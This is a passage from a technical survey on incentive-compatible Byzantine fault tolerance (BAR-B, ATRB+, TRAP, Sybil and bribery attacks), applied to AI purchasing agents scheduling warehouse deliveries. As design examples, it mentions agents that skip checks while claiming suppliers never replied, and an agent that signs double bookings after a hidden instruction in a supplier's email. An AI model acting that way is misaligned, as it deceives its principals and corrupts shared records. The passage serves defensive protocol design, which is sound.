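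Participants need an incentive even to resend lost messages. On an ordinary two-way Internet connection, each reply also confirms that the previous message arrived. If a reply is lost, its sender can save effort by waiting for the other side to resend its own message. If both sides wait, neither resends anything. BAR-B uses a separate channel for each direction and makes the sender responsible for resending. Each confirmation must contain a fingerprint of the message, so the recipient cannot stop the resending by confirming a message it never received.

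When a member can choose between several valid messages, the truthful one must not use more resources than the others. The padded time-out message is one example. Another is a member's report of which colleagues are up to date. A member could save bandwidth by leaving names off a list, so it instead sends a 1 or 0 for every member, which keeps the report the same length.

BAR-B uses penance to discourage bad timing. When a proposer is late, the others should call for a new leader. A selfish member may prefer to wait, since the command might go through in the meantime and make its call unnecessary. The new leader notes which calls arrive much earlier or later than it expects from its own clock, and publishes their senders' names the next time it proposes. If the group accepts the proposal, the named members must each send an extra message to everyone except the proposer. This exception keeps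 truthful reporting from creating work for the proposer. The designer has to make the penance more work than a member can expect to avoid by waiting.

*Rationality-proof consensus* (Martin and Jung, 2018) deals with early calls differently. If one participant's clock runs at most r times as fast as another's and the waiting time is T, the new leader rejects calls that arrive before T/r. With a waiting time of ten seconds and clocks that differ by at most 10%, it rejects calls that arrive before 9.1 seconds. A member that waits the full ten seconds by its own clock can be certain that its call will count, while a member that calls earlier risks having it rejected.

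### Turning silence into evidence

Offences are easiest to punish when they produce proof of misbehaviour. If a member signs a promise to store a file with a certain fingerprint and later signs and returns a different file, any third party can verify from the two signed messages that the member broke its promise.

An agent that stays silent leaves no such proof. If agent A complains that B ignored a request, B can reply that the request never arrived, and the others cannot tell which is lying. Aiyer and colleagues call this a case of "he said/she said" and settle it by using the shared log as a witness. A enters its request in the log, and B's answer goes there too. Every member has a copy of the log, so B cannot deny having received the request. If the deadline passes without an answer, the members sign a statement saying so. Signatures from t + 1 members, which is two in the warehouse,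 are enough to prove B's silence.

Members' clocks may disagree about when a deadline has passed, and a selfish member might misreport the time. Each proposal therefore carries a timestamp. In the extended report by Aiyer and colleagues, the official time is the median of the latest 2t + 1 timestamps, but it never moves backwards. With t = 1, the median is the middle of three timestamps, so one false timestamp cannot push the official time outside the range of the other two.

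Passing every request through the log would be slow, because every member would receive every file. BAR-B therefore lets A enter only a short summary, called a vow, and send the full request directly to B. If B doesn't answer, A puts the full request in the log, and B then has to answer there, which uses more of its resources. B can expect A to do this because each member has a limited number of slots for open requests, 40 in the prototype, and A cannot reuse a request's slot until it enters either B's reply or the full request.

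In the warehouse, sending a request through the log means sending it seven times. If A sends the request directly to B, A sends it once and needs the log only if B is Byzantine. The chance of that is one in seven if A has no idea which agent is Byzantine. The expected number of sends is therefore 1 + (1/7 × 7) = 2, so both A and B prefer to deal directly.

### Receipts, audits and eviction

When a member stores a piece of someone else's file, it gives the owner a signed receipt and keeps the owner's signed request. The owner presents the receipt to get the piece back. The storing member may then return the piece, prove that the 30-day storage period has expired, prove that the owner has since replaced the piece, or show that it is recovering from a crash. Any other signed answer proves misbehaviour.

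Audits catch members that use more space than they are entitled to. Each member keeps one list of receipts for the pieces it has stored with others and another for the pieces it stores for them. An auditor collects both lists from the audited member and from t randomly chosen members, then compares them. If a receipt that should appear on two lists is missing from one, this proves that somebody cheated.

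Auditing benefits the group but requires effort from the auditor, so selfish members would leave it to others. BAR-B requires each member to submit the result of a recent audit to the log at regular intervals. Members must also regularly submit either a proof of misbehaviour or a statement that they have none. The statement is at least as long as a proof, so nobody saves effort by covering for a cheat.

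When a proof reaches the log, every member evicts the offender. Aiyer and colleagues chose this penalty for simplicity and mention milder ones, such as suspending the offender or requiring it to contribute more storage.

A member whose disk fails has also broken its promises, but it needs the service to recover its data. BAR-B gives each member three linked identities and one more every two years, and a member can switch to the next one after a crash. The new identity takes over the old one's unfinished obligations, so a member cannot escape work by switching.

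### Listing every deviation

To prove that following their broadcast protocol is a Nash equilibrium, Aiyer and colleagues list its 11 types of message in a table. For each type, they prove that a member gains nothing by withholding the message, changing its contents or sending it at another time. They also cover members that send additional messages. These are some of their arguments:

| Deviation | Why it doesn't pay |
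|---|---|
| Withholding an expected message | The recipient ignores the member, and with the Byzantine members' help this can shut it out of the log permanently |
| Sending an unexpected message | The recipient treats the member as Byzantine |
| Calling for a new leader too early | The empty result takes as much bandwidth as the command, and the proposer will propose the command again anyway |
| Calling for a new leader too late | The expected penance exceeds the expected saving |
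| Denying having seen the proposer's command | The false answer is as long as the true one, and only the proposer cares about the result |
| Altering a decided result | The result carries other members' signatures, which nobody can forge |

With this method, the designer has to consider even trivial messages. But the designer examines departures one message at a time, which leaves some doubt about strategies that combine several departures. The proof for Just TRB instead covers complete strategies. Clement and colleagues group these strategies by how many other participants remain on good terms with the one following the strategy, and show that no group does better than compliance.

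*BAR Games* (Clement, Napper and colleagues, 2006) suggests shortening the proof by changing the protocol first. If the correct messages always use the fewest resources of any a recipient would accept, a selfish participant either sends exactly those or openly refuses to send anything. The designer then only has to rule out refusal. One way to do this is to remove redundancy, so that losing a single message between two non-Byzantine participants could break the service they want. Fault-tolerant protocols usually include redundancy on purpose, so this approach restricts the designer's choices.

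The length of the list also depends on what the designer thinks the participants want. Martin and Jung describe a trade-off in which a utility function with more costs and benefits fits more real participants but makes the protocol and the proof longer. If the function is simpler, more participants will want something it leaves out, and they count towards t.

Martin and Jung give the example of admitting new members to a blockchain, a shared ledger like Bitcoin's. Each new member reduces the others' expected rewards, so selfish members would leave the newcomer's application out of their blocks. In the protocol Martin and Jung sketch, a proposer loses its reward if t + 1 members sign a statement that it ignored an application they had forwarded. The seven firms have a similar motive to keep out an eighth, which would compete with them for slots. A proof that accounts only for the resources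 used to send messages would omit this motive.

Most of these arguments also rely on future turns. Aiyer and colleagues treat exclusion as an infinite loss because it ends an unlimited series of benefits. A firm leaving the warehouse on Friday has little to lose by then. *Asynchrony and Collusion in the N-party BAR Transfer Problem* (Vilaça, Denysyuk and Rodrigues, 2012) presents incentives for a single transfer of data from several producers to several consumers. Consumers forward the producers' signatures to a trusted observer, which rewards everyone whose participation the signatures prove.

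The protocol also tolerates some collusion, in that colluders deviate only in ways that look like compliance to everyone else. With one Byzantine producer and two colluding ones, it needs at least four producers. The warehouse operator could act as the observer and pay a departing firm's last reward only after checking the signatures, but then the firms would have to trust the operator.

### What the incentives cost

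Aiyer and colleagues measured a prototype on ordinary computers of the time. One broadcast took less than 60 milliseconds with 5 members and about 175 with 23. Castro and Liskov's protocol took 15 milliseconds on less powerful machines. The gap came partly from the programming language but mainly from digital signatures, which BAR-B needs because everyone must be able to check a proof of misbehaviour. The older protocol could use faster authentication codes that only the recipient can check.

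In a group of 11 machines, a member backed up 100 MB in 219 seconds and retrieved it in 90. It could recover the data even if three of the ten machines storing it failed. Restoring everything after a disk failure took just under six minutes. Sending requests directly after a vow cut the time to store a 2 MB file by 40% and reduced traffic to a fifth. An audit of a system with 44,000 stored pieces, or about 28 GB of backups, used 38 MB of traffic.

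These figures show that the mechanisms had acceptable overhead, but not whether selfish owners would comply, because the machines ran the prescribed software, mostly without failures. The argument that owners would comply depends on the proofs and their assumptions. Aiyer and colleagues also recommend dividing large systems into groups of 10 to 30 members, but they left communication between groups for future work.

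For AI agents, the broadcast would take relatively little time, since a purchasing agent may spend many seconds on the model calls for one check and only a fraction of a second on the messages. This also changes which savings the designer has to offset. Padding messages to a standard length removes the reward for sending a short one, but an agent can still save the model calls by approving a booking without checking it.

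### A procedure for the purchasing agents

The following steps adapt BAR-B to the delivery schedule:

1. Write down what each firm gains and pays, including model calls and any benefit from a rival's delay.
2. Choose t and have the warehouse operator issue one key to each firm. Seven agents allow t = 1. If two Byzantine agents are plausible, add an eighth agent.
3. Let the agents propose in a fixed order. Each turn ends with the proposer's booking or with none, and nobody may substitute another booking.
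4. Turn judgements into rules that ordinary software can apply. For example, a load fits a slot if the number of pallets times two minutes is no more than the length of the slot.
5. Make checks leave evidence. Each agent asks the supplier to confirm the order and receives a signed reply addressed to that agent, which the others cannot reuse. An approval has to include the confirmation, and a refusal has to include the supplier's denial or the failed calculation.
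6. Require every agent to answer every proposal. If an agent fails to answer, the others send it nothing until it does. A booking needs answers from five of the six agents other than the proposer.
7. Set deadlines that allow for slow model calls, and impose extra work for missing them. BAR-B's ten-second limit would probably be too short.
8. Use vows and the shared log for tasks that belong to one agent. If agent B keeps the delivery notes for March, the others ask B directly and turn to the log if it stays silent.
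9. List the proofs of misbehaviour and the penalty for each before the system starts. Two signed bookings by one agent for the same slot are a proof, and so is an approval of a load that breaks the pallet rule.
10. For every message, ask what an agent would gain by withholding it, changing it, or sending it early or late. Also consider messages that the protocol doesn't call for. Where a deviation pays, change the protocol and repeat this step.

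Applying the last step reveals a gap in the fifth. An agent can skip the check and claim that the supplier never replied. Like a time-out, this excuse is sometimes true, so the other agents cannot punish it as a lie. The designer can discourage it by giving any agent that uses it an extra task that takes at least as much work as the check, such as filing the paperwork for the next delivery.

The fifth step also helps with the problem that Reynouard and colleagues found, in which nobody checks because one check rarely changes the result. An agent now can't send a valid answer without the supplier's reply, whether or not its answer changes the result. But this only works if suppliers agree to sign their replies and do not collude with the agents.

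Eviction also needs a limit. If the firms evict two of the seven agents, five remain, which is the minimum for t = 1. Before evicting a third, the firms have to admit a replacement or choose a milder penalty.

### What counts as proof against an AI agent

Signatures, deadlines and receipts work for AI agents much as they do for other software, because they concern which messages an agent sent and when, not how it chose them. Ordinary code can hold the signing key, manage the queues and keep the log, leaving the language model only the decisions that need judgement. Few systems are built this way. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) observes that most frameworks for groups of language-model agents treat errors as unintentional, and describes one exception, BlockAgents, which adds tamper-evident records and incentives.

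The contents of an answer are harder to check. BAR-B only has to compare a returned file with its fingerprint. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) extended this kind of accountability to other software. Each machine keeps a tamper-evident log of its messages, and other machines replay the log with a reference copy of the program. If the outputs differ from those in the log, they have proof of a fault. This works only if a correct machine always produces the same output from the same inputs.

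A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so an honest agent may give a different answer when it runs again. A rival would also need the agent's model, instructions and context to replay its work, and the agent's firm has good reason to keep these private. Suppose an agent writes that a load "should fit if the driver is on time", and the truck then blocks the bay for an extra hour. The agent's signature proves that it wrote the sentence, but not that it skipped the check or meant to cause the delay.

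Classical Byzantine guarantees can still hold for LLM-based agents. The rule that two quorums share an honest member doesn't depend on how the members make decisions. If honest agents sign only one booking per slot and no more than t agents are Byzantine, randomness in the agents' decisions cannot cause a double booking. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) is therefore too sweeping in concluding that these guarantees do not apply because the agents' behaviour is neither deterministic nor verifiable. The agents do lose the ability to prove that a particular judgement was dishonest.

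Haeberlen and colleagues distinguish between machines that others have proved faulty and machines that they only suspect. In their system, a machine is suspected while it fails to acknowledge a message, and the suspicion ends once it does. Similarly, a designer can respond to poor answers from AI agents with a second check or a review by the owner, and evict agents only for offences that the signatures prove.

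A vote among the other agents cannot replace such proof. Two signatures are enough to establish B's silence because every honest agent can see in its own copy of the log that the deadline passed. But whether B's advice was bad is a matter of opinion, and honest agents that run on the same model may all make the same mistake. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) starts from the related difficulty that an agent cannot tell on its own whether a message's sender is trustworthy or Byzantine.

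Some harmful conduct breaks no rule. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a storage system whose users declare how much space they contribute. If zero is a valid entry, no audit will find a user at fault for entering it, so the designer has to set a minimum. In the warehouse, an agent might book every popular slot and cancel the day before. The firms can stop this by limiting cancellations, and any cancellation over the limit then produces signed evidence of a violation.

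A valid proof shows which key signed, but not why. If a hidden instruction in a supplier's email makes an agent sign two bookings for one slot, the proof is as valid as it would be against a saboteur. The group has to stop accepting the agent's signatures in either case, but permanent eviction would also punish a firm that did nothing wrong. One remedy, based on BAR-B's spare identities, would be to let the firm restart the agent with a clean context and a new key up to a fixed number of times, taking over its unfinished tasks each time.

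## Making use of participants who are honest anyway

The incentives in BAR-B and Just TRB treat every participant that isn't Byzantine as selfish. Both protocols therefore work even if nobody is honest, but an IC-BFT protocol has to leave out any useful task that the group can neither reward nor police, such as the daily summary in the delivery schedule. Honest agents would send the summary if the protocol required it. Without it, copies that have fallen behind catch up slowly, even if five of the seven agents are honest.

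Martin wanted to recover this lost work by letting honest and selfish participants behave differently within one protocol.

### A set of permitted behaviours

In Martin's framework, honest participants follow the suggested protocol, and selfish ones may follow any protocol in the rational envelope, which always includes the suggested one. For the delivery schedule, the suggested protocol could include the daily summary, and the envelope could contain versions with and without it.

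Selfish participants must have no reason to leave the envelope. The suggested protocol and the envelope form a BAR equilibrium if, for every protocol a selfish participant might consider, some protocol in the envelope is at least as good for it:

estimated utility of any protocol ≤ estimated utility of some protocol in the envelope.

This must hold regardless of what the participant has learned about the others so far. The estimate is pessimistic because it is the lowest average payoff over an endless series of runs, across all possibilities for which participants are honest or Byzantine, what the Byzantine participants do, and which permitted protocols the other selfish participants choose.

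A protocol is then BAR-tolerant with at most t Byzantine and at least a honest participants if it meets two conditions:

1. Its promised properties hold whatever the Byzantine participants do, while up to n − t − a selfish participants each follow any protocol in the envelope and the rest follow the suggested one.
2. The suggested protocol and the envelope form a BAR equilibrium.

The number a determines how much the guarantee depends on honesty. If a = 0, the properties must hold even when every non-Byzantine participant is selfish. If the schedule stays correct only because at least one honest agent sends summaries, then a is at least 1, and the guarantee no longer holds once the last honest firm leaves the warehouse.

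Punishment can keep selfish participants inside the envelope, but only if punishing doesn't hurt the punisher, who would otherwise skip it. Martin advises choosing an envelope that makes as many departures as possible detectable. For each undetectable departure, the designer has to prove that a selfish participant gains nothing by it.

### A broadcast that gives idle participants more work

Martin's example, ATRB+, is a version of terminating reliable broadcast for synchronous networks. Each participant is either busy or idle, and sending and signing messages costs an idle participant a tenth as much. (Martin chose this fraction arbitrarily.) The protocol shifts work to idle participants, although nobody can check who is idle:

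1. The participants take turns as sender. A sender attaches its status, busy or idle, to its proposal, and the others record the status if the broadcast succeeds. At the start, everyone counts as busy.
2. All participants use these records to work out the same list of t + 2 relays. Idle participants come first, and within each group, those whose turn comes soonest after the sender's.
3. The sender signs its proposal and sends it only to the relays.
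4. In the following rounds, relays write to everyone except the sender, while the others write only to relays. In the last round, round t + 1, everyone except the sender writes to everyone else except the sender.
5. Each participant then accepts the proposal or records "sender faulty", as in the Dolev-Strong algorithm.

With seven agents and t = 2, there are four relays. If agent 1 is the sender and all the others count as busy, the relays are agents 2 to 5. If agents 6 and 7 have instead reported that they are idle, the relays are agents 6, 7, 2 and 3.

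A selfish agent always claims to be busy, which the envelope permits. An IC-BFT protocol would have to give agents an incentive to report their status truthfully, which is difficult when nobody can verify the reports. In ATRB+, the lie cannot cause disagreement because each status is sent inside a broadcast, so all non-Byzantine participants record the same status. If everyone is selfish, participants take equal turns doing the relay work. Any honest participants do more of it when they are idle and an equal share when they are busy.

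How much work moves depends on the size of the group. With seven participants and t = 2, each relay must send 23 messages, and everyone else except the sender must send 18. With 30 participants and t = 5, the figures are 286 and 112. If a busy relay in the larger group swaps roles with an idle participant, and all messages are equally long, their combined burden falls from the equivalent of about 297 busy-time messages to 141.

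An earlier design by Dolev and Strong used only t + 1 relays. Martin adds one because selfish participants care about each other's status. When an idle participant becomes busy, somebody else may have to relay in its place, so a selfish relay might try to suppress the broadcast that announces the change. At least two of the t + 2 relays are not Byzantine, so a single selfish relay cannot block the announcement. Counting the sender, the group therefore needs at least t + 3 members.

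Martin proves that if a participant saves effort in any other way, the others shun it until it sends penance messages, which take more effort than it saved. Only relays exchange these messages, so the punishments don't disturb busy participants. The guarantees hold with a = 0. Martin and Alvisi explain in *How to Leverage Altruism* (2007) that a protocol of this kind becomes an ordinary IC-BFT protocol when there are no honest participants. Martin did not measure how much ATRB+ saves in practice.

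### Why cooperation can unravel from the last exchange

ATRB+ uses honesty to improve performance, but its punishments rely on an endless series of turns, so they do not deter a firm that is about to leave the warehouse. If the others expect it to stop cooperating on its last day, they have less reason to cooperate with it the day before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier day. In *It's on Me! The Benefit of Altruism in BAR Environments*, Wong, Leners and Alvisi (2010) argue that honest participants can solve this problem.

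The technical report version, by Wong and Alvisi, models the last exchange as a game between two participants. Suppose the departing firm's agent, the holder, has a delivery note that another agent, the requester, needs. In each round the holder can send the note or do nothing, and then the requester can ask for it or do nothing. Sending or reading a message lowers an agent's payoff, and the network loses some messages. The holder's only gain from sending the note is that the requester may stop asking.

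If both agents are selfish or Byzantine and the number of rounds is limited, no equilibrium exists in which a selfish holder sends the note or a selfish requester asks for it:

1. The requester asks only if the holder might still send the note afterwards. The last request must therefore come before the last time the holder might send it.
2. The holder sends the note only to prevent later requests. The last time it might send the note must therefore come before the last request.
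3. Both cannot be true, so neither agent does anything.

Removing the limit on rounds does not help if some Byzantine participants never send anything or never stop asking. After enough fruitless rounds, a selfish agent becomes almost certain that its partner is Byzantine and gives up.

Honest participants can lead selfish ones to cooperate. An honest holder sends the note in the first round and, when asked again, sends it with a fixed probability. An honest requester keeps asking until the note arrives. A selfish requester that thinks the holder may be honest therefore has a reason to ask, and a selfish holder that expects repeated requests has a reason to send the note. Even two selfish participants then cooperate, because neither can be sure that the other is selfish.

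Wong and Alvisi derive how strongly the requester must believe that the holder is honest. Let g be the chance that a request brings the note from an honest holder, v the net value of the note divided by the cost of a request, and m the number of later opportunities to ask. Asking now is worthwhile if the belief is at least

1 / ( (1 − g)ᵐ × g × v + 1 − (1 − g)ᵐ ).

For a note worth 1,000 requests and 19 later opportunities, this gives:

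| Chance that an honest holder's note arrives after a request | Sufficient belief that the holder is honest |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7% |
| 20% | 26% |
| One in three | 87% |
| 50% | 99.9% |

Generous honest holders make cooperation harder to sustain. If an honest holder answers readily, the requester loses little by skipping a request, because a later one will probably succeed. Cooperation is also harder, according to Wong and Alvisi, because silence from a normally generous holder quickly convinces the requester that the holder isn't honest. Lost messages weaken this inference, so an unreliable network can help cooperation.

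In their simulations, fewer than 10% of participants need to be honest when the network loses 5% of messages, even if more than half of the rest are Byzantine. But the plotted simulations assume the contribution is worth 1,000 or 100,000 times the cost of a request. The threat of repeated requests also works only if they burden the holder, and the owner of a purchasing agent could block a former partner's messages with almost no effort.

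### Honest minorities among people and language models

An experiment with people found a similar effect. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round games each over 20 weekdays. In every round, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting always earns a player more in that round, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The players were anonymous and changed partners after every game.

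For about a week, players defected in earlier and earlier rounds, as the unravelling argument predicts, but then the process stopped. Mao and colleagues found that 36 players, almost 40%, consistently cooperated until their partner defected. A selfish player who defects against such a partner gains 2 points once but loses at least 2 in every later round, and so does better by waiting until near the end. In a simulation, when fewer than about 10% of players were consistent cooperators, the selfish players kept defecting earlier until they defected in the first round. With 40%, cooperation lasted for thousands of games.

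Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, tried a similar mixture with language models. Groups of five agents running on the same model played ten-round games, and in some groups the researchers told two of the five to keep cooperating and to forgive occasional defections. The effect on the other three depended on the model. Cooperation rose by 14 percentage points with Qwen3-8B and 12 with a small DeepSeek model, barely changed with Olmo, and fell by about 11 points with Llama and 9 with Gemma. Unlike Llama and Gemma, the Qwen, DeepSeek and Olmo models are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. With only five small models, it is hard to tell whether reasoning explains the difference, but the results show that honest agents do not always improve the conduct of others.

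### How many fixed agents a network needs

A designer who can add agents might try to supply the missing honest minority. *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems* (Fu, Chen and Christakis, 2026) analyses this approach for social networks. In its main model, everyone has k neighbours and plays the Prisoner's Dilemma with each. A cooperator loses c to give its neighbour b. People occasionally adopt a neighbour's strategy, favouring neighbours with higher payoffs. Algorithmic agents occupy a share p of the positions, chosen at random. They never change their behaviour, and in this model nobody copies them.

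Fu and colleagues compare two types of agent. Neutral agents give their neighbours nothing. Reciprocating agents treat each neighbour as it treats others, so a cooperator earns b − c from them and a defector earns nothing. If cooperation would otherwise be the less common strategy, reciprocating agents make it the more common one in the long run when

p > (kc/b − 1)/(k − 1).

For neutral agents, the threshold is the one for reciprocating agents divided by c/b. In the example that Fu and colleagues simulate, k is 4 and c/b is 2/7, so the thresholds are about 5% for reciprocating agents and 17% for neutral ones.

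Adding agents increases cooperation only up to a point. In the same example, the formula predicts that 42% of people cooperate when there are no agents. With reciprocating agents, cooperation peaks at about 78%, when they fill about 42% of positions. With neutral agents, it peaks at about 56%, when they fill about 48%. Beyond the peak, cooperation declines towards 50%, the level that random choice would produce.

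Adding even neutral agents helps at first because they separate cooperators from the defectors who exploit them. When there are too many agents, people have few human neighbours to copy, so cooperators cannot form clusters and cooperation cannot spread. *Unbiased third-party bots lead to a tradeoff between cooperation and social payoffs* (2024) likewise found that too few bots fail to support cooperators, and that bots surrounding a cluster of cooperators can lower its members' payoffs and expose it to defectors.

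These percentages are not targets for the share of honest participants in a protocol. They come from a model in which payoffs only weakly influence imitation, and they measure cooperation among the people, not the agents. Cooperation declines past the peak because the agents in the model block imitation, whereas a purchasing agent that signs only valid bookings does not stop anyone else from doing the same.

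Simply adding well-behaved agents to a group may not be the best way to use them. *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) reports experiments with 1,024 people in 64 networks. Bots that influenced whom people chose as partners raised cooperation from 60.4% to 79.4% and did better than the other strategies tested.

### Why honest agents may not last

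Honest participants provide stability but can lose a lot by doing so. In Mao and colleagues' experiment, the steady cooperators earned less than the other players on every day after the first. In ATRB+, an idle participant that reports its status truthfully may do more than twice the work of one that lies. The language models that kept choosing stag after a betrayal scored far below those that stopped.

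Owners who see these disadvantages may replace an honest agent with a selfish one. *CoopEval* (2026) and *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated this kind of selection and found that selfish behaviour came to dominate and left the whole group worse off, at least in large groups or without a mechanism to support cooperation. A protocol that relies on honest agents can therefore reduce their number.

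Setting a = 0 for safety and liveness, so that neither depends on honest agents, limits the damage if those agents disappear. The seven firms can let honest agents send summaries and relay messages to speed up scheduling, but the rule against double bookings should never depend on this extra work. If the honest agents disappear, scheduling becomes slower but the schedule stays correct.

The firms should also limit how much extra work an honest agent accepts. Wong and Alvisi's results suggest that when honest holders answer only some requests, they use fewer resources and selfish requesters are easier to motivate. The firms could compensate relays, for example by giving an agent that has done more than its share first choice of an unloading slot. If the slot is worth more to the agent than the effort of relaying, even a selfish agent has a reason to admit that it is idle.

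## Collusion, false identities and outside payments in open systems

Even with a = 0, the delivery schedule's guarantees depend on the warehouse operator issuing one key to each firm. Suppose the operator lets any haulier or parts dealer connect an agent without checking who owns it. One owner can then run several agents, strangers can form coalitions, and someone outside the warehouse can pay an agent to break the rules.

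Researchers have studied these problems most in blockchains. Many blockchains are permissionless, meaning that anyone can take part by generating a cryptographic key. The blockchain equivalent of a double booking is double spending, in which an attacker gets two groups to accept conflicting blocks and so spends the same coins twice. *TRAP* (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli, 2021) reports that attackers double-spent $70,000 in Bitcoin Gold and $5.6 million in Ethereum Classic in 2020.

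### One owner, many agents

In a Sybil attack, one owner poses as many participants to gain more influence. *Fortytwo* (2025), which describes a network of cooperating AI models, cites a 2002 paper by Douceur for the problem. The attack defeats any rule that relies on counting participants. If one of the seven firms registers two extra agents, the group has nine members, three of them under one owner. A group of nine can tolerate only two Byzantine members, so this owner can break the schedule.

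AI agents make such attacks easy because copying one requires almost no effort. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human owners behind the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, an average of about 88 agents per owner. Owning many agents is not an attack in itself, but a vote among these agents would not have shown how many people agreed.

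Blockchains respond by tying influence to something harder to copy than a key. Under proof of work this is computing power, and under proof of stake it is money committed to the system. Splitting either among a hundred keys adds no influence. Azouvi and Hicks estimate that controlling half of Bitcoin's computing power for one hour would have required about $670,000 in May 2019. *Fortytwo* points out that these methods favour participants with more capital. In the warehouse, the largest firm could outvote the other six.

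Proof of personhood aims to give each human one vote, for example by checking biometric data. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) explains that this does not work for AI agents, which have no body to check. It lists fingerprints of the underlying model, statements from operators and deposits as possible substitutes, but treats the problem as unsolved. A model fingerprint would also give the wrong count in the warehouse, since two rival firms may use the same model.

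### Ford and Böhme's argument

Limiting each owner to one agent would still leave the problem of outside payments. Ford and Böhme (2019), in *Rationality is Self-Defeating in Permissionless Systems*, argue that an open system cannot rely on its participants' self-interest for security. They make three assumptions:

- Anyone can join under a weak identity, such as a bare cryptographic key. Joining may require a modest fee.
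- The system does not control most of the world's wealth, so an outsider can raise or borrow as much money as the whole system is worth.
- The system depends on its behavioural assumption. There is something that selfish participants supposedly never do because they would lose by it, and doing it would break the system or at least make failure noticeably more likely.

The argument then runs as follows:

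1. An attacker joins and behaves well for as long as it takes to get into position, paying any fees or deposits.
2. On an outside market, the attacker bets that the system's currency will fall. It does this by short selling, which means selling borrowed coins in the hope of buying them back for less.
3. The attacker does what selfish participants supposedly never do, and the system visibly fails.
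4. The price drops, and the attacker's profit on the bet exceeds its losses inside the system.
5. Seen from inside, the attacker threw money away, so it looked Byzantine. Seen from outside, it acted selfishly throughout.

Suppose an open scheduling network has issued coins worth $10 million. An attacker borrows $4 million worth of coins and sells them, then double-books bays across the network and forfeits $1 million in deposits. If the coin's price falls by 60%, the attacker earns $2.4 million from the short sale, or $1.4 million after subtracting the lost deposits. A proof that nobody gains by double-booking would include the lost deposits but not the profit from the short sale.

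Ford and Böhme's argument does not fully support their conclusion that rationality assumptions are useless for security in open systems and that designers should assume Byzantine behaviour from the start. The attacker's profit depends on how much others will bet on the system's survival. If the deposits in the example were $3 million, the attacker would have to sell more than $5 million of borrowed coins, half of all that exist, and might not find enough buyers. Large deposits can therefore make an attack unprofitable, but the designer, who does not control the outside market, cannot prove that they will. Ford and Böhme add that such markets grow with the system, so its protection weakens as it succeeds. They call their argument a rough and informal sketch.

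They also describe several ways to escape it. One is to close the membership and identify each participant, so that anyone who breaks the rules can be held to a contract or sued. Another is to admit anyone from a country whose police can find them, as a national digital currency might. A system may also use rewards only to attract members and rely on most of them being honest. Finally, a protocol that works whatever up to t of its participants do does not need the assumption about selfishness.

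Closed membership does not stop outside payments. A competing warehouse could bribe the owner of one of the seven agents to wreck the schedule. But the other six firms would know whom to sue, and the damages could exceed the bribe.

Strong identities require someone to issue them. Mukherjee, Ravi and colleagues (2023) argue that a fully decentralised system cannot simultaneously verify that its users are human, are where they claim to be, and are not sharing or faking credentials. They only sketch a proof, and a purchasing agent does not have to be human. But a Sybil defence needs uniqueness, which they consider hard to establish even on its own without a central authority.

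### Fines and deliberate false bookings

In a closed group, the designer can return to rewards and penalties inside the protocol. The BAR Nash equilibrium of Reynouard and colleagues is the worst-case equilibrium for groups that may also include honest members. Every selfish participant i chooses the strategy that maximises

min over all Byzantine behaviour of uᵢ(its own strategy, Byzantine behaviour, the other selfish strategies, the protocol),

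where uᵢ is its payoff and the honest participants follow the protocol. The definition assumes that participants know how many of each kind there are.

Reynouard and colleagues' main theorem guarantees an equilibrium when the set of available strategies is convex and compact, payoffs vary continuously, and each participant's payoff is concave in its own strategy. Every finite game with random choices meets these conditions. The proof replaces each selfish participant's payoff with its worst case over all Byzantine behaviour. These worst-case payoffs are still continuous and concave, so a standard theorem guarantees a Nash equilibrium among the selfish participants, which is the equilibrium the main theorem promises.

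They apply the idea to members who sign without checking. Let c be the cost of a check, r the reward for signing a block that the group accepts, and F the fine for signing an invalid one. In the warehouse, suppose c = 1, r = 4 and F = 100. If one of the seven agents is Byzantine and proposes a false booking on each of its turns, a seventh of all bookings are false. An agent that signs blindly then pays an average fine of about 14 per booking, far more than the 1 it saves. But if no agent is Byzantine, there are no false bookings to be fined for, so selfish agents stop checking.

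Reynouard and colleagues therefore add trap blocks. Now and then a proposer secretly draws the right to propose an invalid block. It later reveals the evidence that the block was a trap, collects its usual reward, and the members who signed pay the fine. Checking beats blind signing if the probability of a trap satisfies

p > (r + c)/F,

which is 5% in the warehouse, or one booking in 20. This condition is stricter than necessary. A blind signer saves c on every booking and loses at least F − r on each false one, so it is enough that p > c/(F − r), or about 1%.

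With fines and traps, checking is an equilibrium for any number of selfish members, provided the Byzantine members cannot block valid bookings. If a booking needs five of seven signatures, up to two members can be Byzantine. However, if at most three of the seven are honest, there is also an equilibrium in which the selfish members sign nothing. Reynouard and colleagues advise against punishing silence, because a silent member may have lost its connection.

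These results do not rule out collusion. Three agents could share one check and split its cost, but a Byzantine checker could then get the other two to sign any false booking. Reynouard and colleagues suggest paying part of the fine to whoever reports the offence. A selfish checker that recognises a trap could then tell its partners that the booking is valid and collect a reward for reporting both. The researchers warn that this may fail in a long-running system, where continued collusion can save an agent more than a single reward pays.

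### Paying colluders to betray one another

TRAP builds a whole agreement protocol around such betrayals. It works on networks with unpredictable delays, and Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli designed it for coalitions too large for ordinary Byzantine agreement. For the delivery schedule, it would work like this:

1. Every agent pays a deposit.
2. The agents reach a preliminary decision. If a coalition makes two groups of honest agents accept different bookings, the conflicting signatures prove the guilt of at least three agents.
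3. Each agent broadcasts an encrypted message, which contains either a fingerprint of its preliminary decision or proof of the fraud. The agents then tell one another which encrypted messages they have received.
4. The agents release their decryption keys. If five fingerprints match, the booking is final.
5. If a message contains proof of fraud, the group picks one booking by a fixed rule. One of the agents that submitted proof, chosen at random, receives a reward, and the other exposed agents lose their deposits.

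The encryption protects the traitor. Without it, Byzantine members could watch for a betrayal and quickly submit the same proof to compete for the reward, which might deter a selfish member from betraying them.

The protocol tolerates k selfish colluders and t Byzantine participants if

n > max(3k/2 + 3t, 2(k + t)).

For seven agents, this gives:

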